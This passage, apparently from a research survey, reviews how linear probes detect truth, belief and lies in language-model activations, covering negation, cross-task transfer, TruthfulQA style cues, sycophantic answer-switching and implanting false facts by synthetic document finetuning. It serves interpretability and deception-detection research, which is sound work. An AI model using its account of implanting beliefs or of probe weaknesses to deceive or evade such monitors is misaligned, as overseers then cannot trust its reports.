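A mass-mean probe fitted only to affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. Measured from the average of the negated statements, a true negated statement then scores

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are at right angles. A false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. If t_G and t_P are equally long, both scores are zero and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones higher.

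Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, at least in this simplified picture. Half of the true statements then contain +t_P and half contain −t_P, so t_P drops out of the average and the probe points along t_G alone. Bürger and colleagues also train their classifier on both kinds. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), the method centres the activations and fits one direction to the truth labels by least squares. It fits another by logistic regression to predict whether the statement is negated, then trains a small classifier on each activation's positions along the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report that this classifier was right about 95 percent of the time on simple statements.

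The lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for the larger share. If these shares are used in place of the squared lengths in the formula, a probe trained on affirmative statements should give inverted results on negated ones at layer 7, useless results around layer 12 and good results later. This roughly matches the measurements, in which the inverted results came from layers 4 to 10 and transfer became good in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models encode truth.

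Bao and colleagues argue that failures on negation come from the model more than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold. They also used only one layer for each model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched. Some of the failures may therefore disappear if the probes are trained a few layers later.

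### Questions, counting and arithmetic

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes transferred to pairs of facts joined by "and" and, less well on some topics, to pairs joined by "or". They also transferred to distinguishing right from wrong answers in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU questions. Changing three of the five worked examples in the prompt from correct to incorrect made almost no difference, so the probes were responding to the final answer and not to the general reliability of the text.

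A more practical test, using trivia questions, showed that the probe transfers to Llama's own answers but classes most of the wrong ones as true. Llama generated 20 answers to each question, and 55.3 percent of the answers were correct. The probe classed 80.3 percent of them as true, and 64.1 percent of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the correct answers and about 65 percent of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.64.

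Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models of modest size answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe for each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology questions and mathematical word problems mostly did not transfer outside their own fields. The cosine similarity between two probes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at right angles, was usually below 0.5. When a penalty limited each probe to a few of the activation's numbers, probes for different tasks also used mostly different numbers.

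The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because Azizian and colleagues count directions as nearly orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, which includes angles only just over 60 degrees. The activations in their main model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore low but far above chance.

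The two studies also label different things. Most of Bao and colleagues' tests use statements or answers supplied to the model, many of which it can recognise as false. Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers. When a model answers wrongly, it often has no better answer available, so it probably believes many of its wrong answers. A probe can separate those from the right answers only by detecting something like uncertainty. The model may represent uncertainty about a biology question differently from uncertainty about a sum, even if it represents the truth of supplied statements the same way across subjects.

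Poulis and colleagues avoided this complication by using only supplied statements and varying the number of steps needed to check them. Some statements give the number of listed cities in a particular country, and others are equations with one, two or three operations. Probes trained on single city facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs joined by "and". They also worked for counts over two cities, which a model can check without really counting, but transfer dropped sharply for longer lists. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The activations therefore contained usable information about whether the longer counts were right, but along a different direction.

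Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Transfer from arithmetic to facts was better. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations averaged 0.96 on the city statements. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. The largest model tested had about 9 billion parameters. Still, a city-trained probe may give no clear result on an economic claim because the claim takes several steps to assess, rather than because it is contested.

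Transfer also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the truth directions in the two versions were almost orthogonal, and at some layers probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the version with the question. A prefix of random words had little effect, so prompt length alone does not explain the difference. An instruction to read the sentence also shifted the directions, but it did not change transfer between tasks in the same way as the question did.

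Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that their probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably. A fair test on contested claims therefore needs a control set of settled facts in the same format and of similar difficulty. If the probe fails on the control, its score on the contested claims is uninformative.

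### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why probes transfer so well in some experiments and so badly in others. They assembled definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. The ethical statements came from an existing collection of judgements about everyday conduct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each other type, half of them false, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand.

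| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Ying and colleagues presented each of these statements as the model's reply to a request for a fact, averaged the layer 33 activations over the whole reply, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The probes achieved AUROCs above 0.95 on new statements of the type they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types also worked well on the other four, and the AUROC from definitional to empirical statements was 0.99. These figures are somewhat favourable, because the researchers had chosen the layer and the type of probe to maximise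 transfer among these same datasets. But the statements cover much more than city names, and a model with a separate truth direction for every subject would be unlikely to produce these results.

The same probes failed on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they already believe. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who said which answer they preferred. Llama switched from its original answer to the expert's in 8.5 percent of cases, and the researchers counted these new answers as lies. The honest examples use the same question and biography, but the expert prefers Llama's original answer and Llama keeps it. Llama agrees with the expert in both sets of examples,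 so a probe cannot distinguish them by detecting agreement.

These replies may not be lies. A model that defers to a Stanford professor may have been persuaded, and Llama changed its answer more often when it had been less confident. If it was persuaded, a probe for belief should give changed and unchanged answers similar scores, but a probe for truth should still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one version of the dataset, the researchers kept only questions that Llama had originally answered correctly, so every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, and the probes trained on facts failed there as well.

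In the other dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true sentences as lies, although saying what one believes is not lying in the ordinary sense. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations would have one near 1. The probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55, so they followed neither property consistently. Transfer in the opposite direction was worse than chance, at about 0.28.

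Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets together, including three earlier honesty tests in which models lie about insider trading, hide their abilities or play a role. It did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. They take this as evidence for a general truth direction, but that direction cannot represent literal truth, because to succeed on every dataset the probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them after the instruction to be dishonest. On the inverted data, at least, its output depends on what the user has asked for, much like the compliance that caused errors in most of the probes in von Klinski and colleagues' tests.

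### Measuring the similarity of two directions

Plain cosine similarity often makes truth directions look unrelated. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for three sets of questions in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and no pair had a cosine above 0.31. Ying and colleagues obtained values near zero even for some pairs of probes that transfer almost perfectly. They attribute this to activations varying much more along some directions than others. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions and still classify every statement the same way.

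They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations on the test data, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the probe being transferred and w_B is a probe trained on the target dataset. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target statements. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The plain cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, because the probes disagree only on the second number, which hardly varies.

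Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit to the cosine accounts for.) Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between plain cosine and transfer, equivalent to an R² of 0.35. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later repeated the comparison on three models and 24 datasets, some unrelated to truth. The weighted cosine's R² stayed above 0.93, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

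The later paper also proves why the fit is so close. Let *s* be the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for true and false target statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the groups are equally large and the target probe separates them well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise quickly at first and then level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. When *s* is 1, the weighted cosine is 0.45 and AUROC is 0.76. When *s* is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. The fit is looser when the target probe is a mass-mean probe, with an R² of 0.79.

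The proof makes the finding more reliable but less explanatory. The weighted cosine compares the transferred probe with one trained on the target labels, so it largely remeasures how well the transferred probe matches those labels. It doesn't explain why sycophantic answers should have a different direction from facts. It also doesn't help with contested claims, because training the target probe requires an answer key. The paper suggests that unsupervised methods such as Contrast-Consistent Search could supply the target direction, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that this method can pick out any prominent yes-no feature.

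### Whether the model has and uses a general direction

Ying and colleagues point out that failed transfer does not show that a model lacks a general truth direction. For example, a probe fitted to affirmative statements can fail completely on negated ones because it points along t_G + t_P, even though t_G alone separates true from false statements of both kinds. More varied training data can remove some of the components that are specific to one kind of statement. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets and found that training probes on more varied data improved transfer more than adding examples did.

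Successful joint training is weak evidence that a model has a common representation of truth. For example, a model might represent truth about cities along a direction *u* and truth about sums along an orthogonal direction *v*, with city statements not varying along *v* and sums not varying along *u*. A probe pointing along *u* + *v* would then separate true from false statements of both kinds, even though the model has no common representation of truth. With thousands of dimensions and only a dozen or so datasets, many such combinations are possible.

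Azizian and colleagues' results resemble this example. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, and about as well as the sum of those seven probes. When they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially. A network of 16 small probes, with a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better on the missing task. Only tests on a kind of statement absent from the training data can distinguish a general direction from a combination of specific ones.

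Ying and colleagues looked for both shared and dataset-specific directions by erasing directions from the activations. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions found this way were orthogonal, and each had high accuracy across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked on a single dataset and were mostly near chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one type of statement. New probes still worked on the types they were trained on, but no longer transferred to some of the others.

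Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and that many are shared by only some kinds of statement. This explains most of the conflicting results. It also means that no single direction is clearly *the* truth direction, and that two probes can work equally well on facts yet give different results on a new kind of claim.

A steering experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses these directions. The researchers paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, then measured how shifting the model's activations along a direction changed the log probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. On average, directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered the difference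 by 0.07 because it made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one more.

These effects are small, and all the test questions were factual, which gave directions learned from facts an advantage. The general direction came from data that included sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about joint training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific directions, with only the specific ones influencing the output. A probe built on such a combination could still be useful for monitoring, but it would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model use the representation.

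Later training can also change how well a probe transfers. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and the 70B model, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation between sycophantic answers and the other statements may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether changing how a model represents these statements changes its behaviour. Probes that transfer well in a base model may therefore not do so in the chat model built from it. Chat training also shapes how a model answers moral and political questions and how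 it describes itself, but this comparison did not cover such answers.

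## Common misconceptions and false beliefs trained into a model

Most transfer experiments use statements that the model gets right, so a probe for truth and a probe for the model's beliefs would give the same results. Their results would differ only when the model's belief is wrong. A popular misconception may not be such a case, because the model may represent it as false. Researchers can also train a model to hold a false belief that almost nobody shares. The table shows what a perfect probe of each kind would output for a false statement.

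| The false statement | Probe of truth | Probe of belief | Probe of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular falsehood that the model knows to be false | false | false | true |
| A popular falsehood that the model shares | false | true | true |
| An unpopular falsehood that researchers trained the model to accept | false | true, if the training worked | false |

If a probe classes a popular falsehood as true, it may be detecting the model's belief or just the claim's popularity. An implanted falsehood can separate these two explanations. (Falsehoods that a model accepts only while playing a character, such as a medieval physician, raise different questions.)

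### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is the standard test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, and most of the questions concern false beliefs or common misconceptions. The false answers appear often in human writing, so models tend to repeat them. In the original tests, larger models tended to be less truthful.

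Each question has several correct and incorrect answers. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of its advertising, but according to the answer key there is no objectively correct answer. The benchmark's creators now recommend a binary version, which pairs the best correct answer with the best incorrect one. It has 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions have no designated best incorrect answer.

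Recent probing studies of TruthfulQA tend to train on TruthfulQA itself. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. On held-out questions, AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. For four of the models, Cho, Wu and colleagues also tried methods that use only the output, such as the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. These scored between 0.44 and 0.64. On ordinary question sets, output-only methods did about as well as methods that use activations.

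These results suggest that the activations contain usable information about which answer is correct, but not that a probe trained on city locations would find it. Cho and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from misconceptions to other questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, which cover science questions, common-sense questions and claims checked against Wikipedia. When they trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other, so this is only indirect evidence about probes trained on recalled facts.

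Bao and colleagues' probes, which were trained on simple facts, transferred to exam questions, but the wrong options in an exam may not be popular beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests are more relevant because some of the characters hold popular misconceptions. In Llama 3.3 70B, their new probe always ranked the truth above the falsehoods of one such character, a conspiracy theorist. A probe trained on simple facts can therefore reject popular falsehoods that the model represents as false, at least when the probe's training data also separate truth from compliance.

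Probe performance also depends on how familiar the wording is. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to the statements in TruthfulQA and three other datasets, rearranged their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on the altered text each time, so the results don't just reflect the failure of old probes to transfer. AUROC fell on all four datasets as the text became less predictable to the model. A misconception may therefore get a different score when it is worded unusually, even if the model would answer both versions the same way.

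### Surface cues in the answers

A high score on TruthfulQA may also come from the style of the answers. When a question assumes a misconception, the correct answer often denies or qualifies something, as in the razor example, while the incorrect one is a plain assertion. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well style alone distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. They described each answer in the binary version by six features: length, average word length, vocabulary variety, rate of hedging words, number of negations, and whether it opens with a negation. A logistic regression on these features, without using the question or a language model, reached 68.9 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, AUROC fell to 0.592.

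Garg's classifiers, which also used only wording, were no better than chance on the city statements, but the TruthfulQA probes should be compared with a higher baseline. The smallest GPT-2's AUROC of 0.80 is well above 0.5 but not far above 0.715, and a model that small may well not have learned most of the answers. Cho and colleagues found that answer length, paraphrasing and simple statistics of the activations could not explain their results, but they did not address negation, the strongest cue in Namjoo and colleagues' analysis.

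Namjoo and colleagues cleaned the benchmark by repeatedly removing the pair that most strengthened the surface pattern, refitting the classifier after each removal. Once AUROC fell below a chosen limit, they put back any pair that did not push it over the limit again. This left 476 pairs, on which the six cues had an AUROC of 0.528. The cleaned set ranked 14 language models in much the same order as the full set (rank correlation 0.915).

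They then tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA had been using the cues. They trained a logistic regression on representations from each of nine language models and text encoders, once with the full benchmark and once with the cleaned one. The test set had 131 new pairs about misconceptions with the cues reversed, so the false answers were longer, hedged and negated while the true ones were bare assertions.

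| Source of the representations | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |

The table shows five of the nine sources. Across all nine, cleaning significantly improved accuracy for five and made no significant difference for the other four. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs did not produce the same gains, so the gains did not come from using fewer examples.

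Cho and colleagues' probe had reached 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B. The two studies built their classifiers differently, but a result of 26.7 percent, where guessing gives 50, suggests that a classifier can do very well on TruthfulQA by relying on style. Llama's classifier remained below chance even after cleaning, so it had probably learned other cues besides the six. Cleaning made no significant difference on 131 ordinary factual questions written without regard to the cues. The classifiers trained on cleaned data were between 48 and 67 percent accurate on those questions, which is poor for a truth detector.

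Surface cues may also partly explain why Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, on HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers. False answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, whereas correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones. A probe that had partly learned to favour longer answers would therefore do badly on HaluEval. But length predicts correctness very weakly in TruthfulQA, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

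A recall-trained probe cannot learn to use hedging as a cue from statements about cities, but the cues in TruthfulQA could still distort its score. Correct answers there contain more negations, so a probe that handles "not" badly could score too high or too low. The cleaned set is therefore a better test for recall-trained probes too.

### Errors that the model shares

Even a question set with no surface cues would not show whether a probe detects what is true or what the model believes, because the answer key does not record which misconceptions a given model accepts. Suppose a model accepts 30 of 100 popular falsehoods and rejects the other 70. Given the correct and incorrect answer to each question, a perfect truth probe would rank the correct one higher all 100 times, a perfect belief probe 70 times, and a perfect popularity probe never. A score of 70 percent could therefore come from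 a perfect belief probe or a mediocre truth probe.

To tell these apart, researchers have to find out what the model consistently answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more. They called the answer a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

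Tan and colleagues then trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other. Across four models, AUROC was 0.86 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent errors, but only 0.69 to 0.79 when they were consistent errors. They conclude that a model's activations may not contain enough information to detect its consistent errors. But we should expect lower scores from a probe that detects beliefs, because a perfect one would score a firmly held error as highly as a correct answer, giving an AUROC of 0.5. The actual scores were higher than that, perhaps because the model is still less confident in its consistent errors than in its correct answers.

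Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar division by examining how models produce errors. They had models complete sentences about people and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. For example, a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near the city's.

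In LLaMA-3-8B, probes separated correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors. These probes were trained on the same type of error, so poor transfer does not explain the low scores. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. They were 14 percent of answers about the most popular third of subjects and 1 percent of answers about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. But a strong association is not necessarily a belief. A model that completes one sentence with "Chicago" might still give the right birthplace when asked directly, and the experiment did not test for this.

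Whether these results count against a probe depends on its purpose. When a model believes a falsehood, a probe that classes the falsehood as true has detected the model's belief but missed the error. This is a failure if the probe is meant to catch misinformation. It is the correct result if the probe is meant to catch lies, because the model is mistaken rather than lying. A lie detector that flagged every falsehood would raise a false alarm each time the model was wrong.

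As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose feeding one model's answers to a second model, training a probe on the second model's activations, and combining its score with that of the first model's probe. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83. The method helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Although the combined score tracks truth better, it is a worse guide to what the first model believes. It may also help less with popular misconceptions, which two models could easily have learned from the same kind of text.

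### Implanting a false fact

Misconceptions that a model picks up by itself are awkward test cases because researchers must first find them. Researchers can instead create a false belief in the model and see how a probe responds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a system prompt written to make the false fact convincing. Another, mechanistic editing, changes the parts of the network associated with a fact, and it worked poorly.

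The most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then generates ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and writes and revises them. The researchers train the target model further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tends to mention the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

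For example, one model was trained to accept that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Models trained this way repeated their implanted facts and also used them when writing code and when estimating quantities that depended on them only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

The truth probe was a logistic regression on the final token's activation at layer 35, trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Slocum and colleagues checked that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, then applied it to questions with two possible answers, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the real fact. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

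By this measure, most finetuned facts counted as successfully implanted, since their activations looked more like those for known truths than those for known falsehoods. Only the most egregious falsehoods often failed. But the probe gave much the same results for facts that were merely stated in a system prompt, which the models held less firmly. Prompted models often gave up the false fact when told to answer from first principles or when a second model argued for the truth over four turns, while most finetuned models defended it. A high score from a standard truth probe is thus weak evidence of a stable belief, since the probe may respond to whatever the current context presents as true.

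Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, searching for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on all but one of these 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. Including implanted true facts makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

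| Kind of implanted falsehood | Example | Result of the stricter test after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The probes missed all of them |
| Event before the training data end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | The probes detected them |
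| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probes detected them |

Detecting a trained-in false belief with a probe does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to whether text seemed hypothetical or abnormal. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected traces of the documents' style.

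For the egregious facts, the models' behaviour is better evidence. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This model was too inconsistent to count as fully believing the law, and a single probe result would not show that inconsistency.

The probe results also cover a narrow range of formats. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on multiple-choice questions in chat format and applied it to more questions of the same kind, so it is unclear how well it would work on long conversations, where truth probes are known to be weak.

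### Checking whether the belief took hold

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers do not know whether a model believes a false fact implanted by finetuning, even though that knowledge is the apparent advantage of implanted facts over ordinary misconceptions. They still have to test for the belief with the same methods they would use for any other, because the model might be pretending to believe the fact or might accept it only in some contexts. If they use a truth probe to confirm that the implant worked, they cannot then use the implant to show that the probe detects beliefs. The behavioural tests avoid this circularity, but a model that has only learned to act as if the fact were true can also pass them.

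Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide some independent evidence using a different way of reading activations. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network is pushing the model towards. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the lens's output while Qwen3-8B processed answers that went along with a false fact in its prompt. For the original model, these words appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no fact. A model finetuned on documents about a false fact showed no such increase for that fact, but still showed one for other false facts.

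The lens therefore separated prompted facts from finetuned ones, which Slocum and colleagues' standard probe had mostly failed to do. The comparison is inexact because the models and prompts differed. The original Qwen model was also processing answers that another model had written, although the results were similar when the researchers looked only at the prompt. Still, a truth probe can apparently class a prompted claim as true while other parts of the model's activations mark it as false.

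A model without such a mark may still not hold a belief firmly. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the lens found few words for falsehood. Yet when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, this model abandoned it more often than models finetuned on that one fact did.

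## Counterfactual premises, fiction and role-play

A model can go along with a false statement for the length of a conversation, even if nobody has trained it to believe the statement. A user may ask it to suppose something, to continue a story or to speak as someone else. "True" then has at least three possible meanings. A statement is true in the world if things are as it describes. It is true given a premise if it would hold were the premise true and everything else as unchanged as possible. It is true according to a character if the character accepts it. The three come apart for the sentence "The Sun orbits the Earth":

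| Where the sentence appears | True in the world? | True given the premise? | True according to the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | no | there is no premise | there is no speaker |
| After "Suppose that Ptolemy's astronomy is correct" | no | yes | no, since the speaker is only supposing it |
| In a reply from a model playing a medieval astronomer | no | no, since the Earth also moved in the Middle Ages | yes |

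Fiction works much like a supposition, in that "Peter Pan can fly" is true given the story. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on other kinds of statement worked well on such sentences.

Recall-trained probes are trained only on bare statements, so their training labels don't determine the right score for the second and third rows. That depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to measure the model's default belief, so for them the astronomer's sentence should score as false. Someone following a model's reasoning from a hypothesis would want the score to rise after the supposition.

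### Premises before a statement

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much earlier sentences change a probe's score for a later one. One of their prompts begins with a school science question about whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Two premises follow, each marked as correct, saying that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern winter. The target sentence calls one of the answers correct or incorrect. The premises support "December" and contradict "June". A second dataset uses descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. For example, a description of four children playing in water supports the target "The children are wet."

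The researchers also ran each prompt with the premises called incorrect, with unrelated premises, with random letters in place of the premises, and with no premises at all. They used four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and read the activation over the final word, "correct" or "incorrect". The score for a target combines the probe's outputs for the two endings:

p = ½ · [1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]

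Here x⁺ is the version that labels the answer correct, and x⁻ is the version that labels it incorrect. The table gives average scores on the science questions for two logistic regression probes in Llama-2-7B, one trained on prompts without premises and the other on prompts with them.

| Premises before the target | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
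| Supporting, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| None (all targets together) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting, called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Even the probe trained without premises scored supported and contradicted targets very differently. Part of that difference probably comes from the model's prior knowledge, because the supported answers are also the right ones, and the 0.50 pools right and wrong answers. Calling the premises incorrect moved the scores back towards the middle, which prior knowledge alone would not explain.

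The picture descriptions avoid the problem of prior knowledge, but the wording of the target alone often reveals whether it is supported. On this dataset, a probe trained without premises averaged 0.67 for supported targets and 0.31 for contradicted ones. When the prompt called the same descriptions incorrect, the averages were 0.71 and 0.28, so the probe did not adjust properly for whether the description was supposed to be accurate. Schouten and colleagues think the wording of the targets affected the probe.

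Irrelevant text also moved the scores. The researchers divided the size of the shift it caused by the size of the shift caused by the real premises. For the science probe trained without premises, the ratio was 1.04 for random letters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so strings such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" changed a typical score about as much as relevant evidence did. Training with premises reduced the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. A larger model did not help, since the best probe of the same kind in Llama-2-13B had ratios of 1.80 and 1.45 when trained without premises. The ratios ignore direction, so the irrelevant shifts may partly cancel out over many sentences, but they still affect individual scores. If "The Sun orbits the Earth" scores higher after a supposition, the rise is hard to interpret without checking how an unrelated sentence in the same place changes the score.

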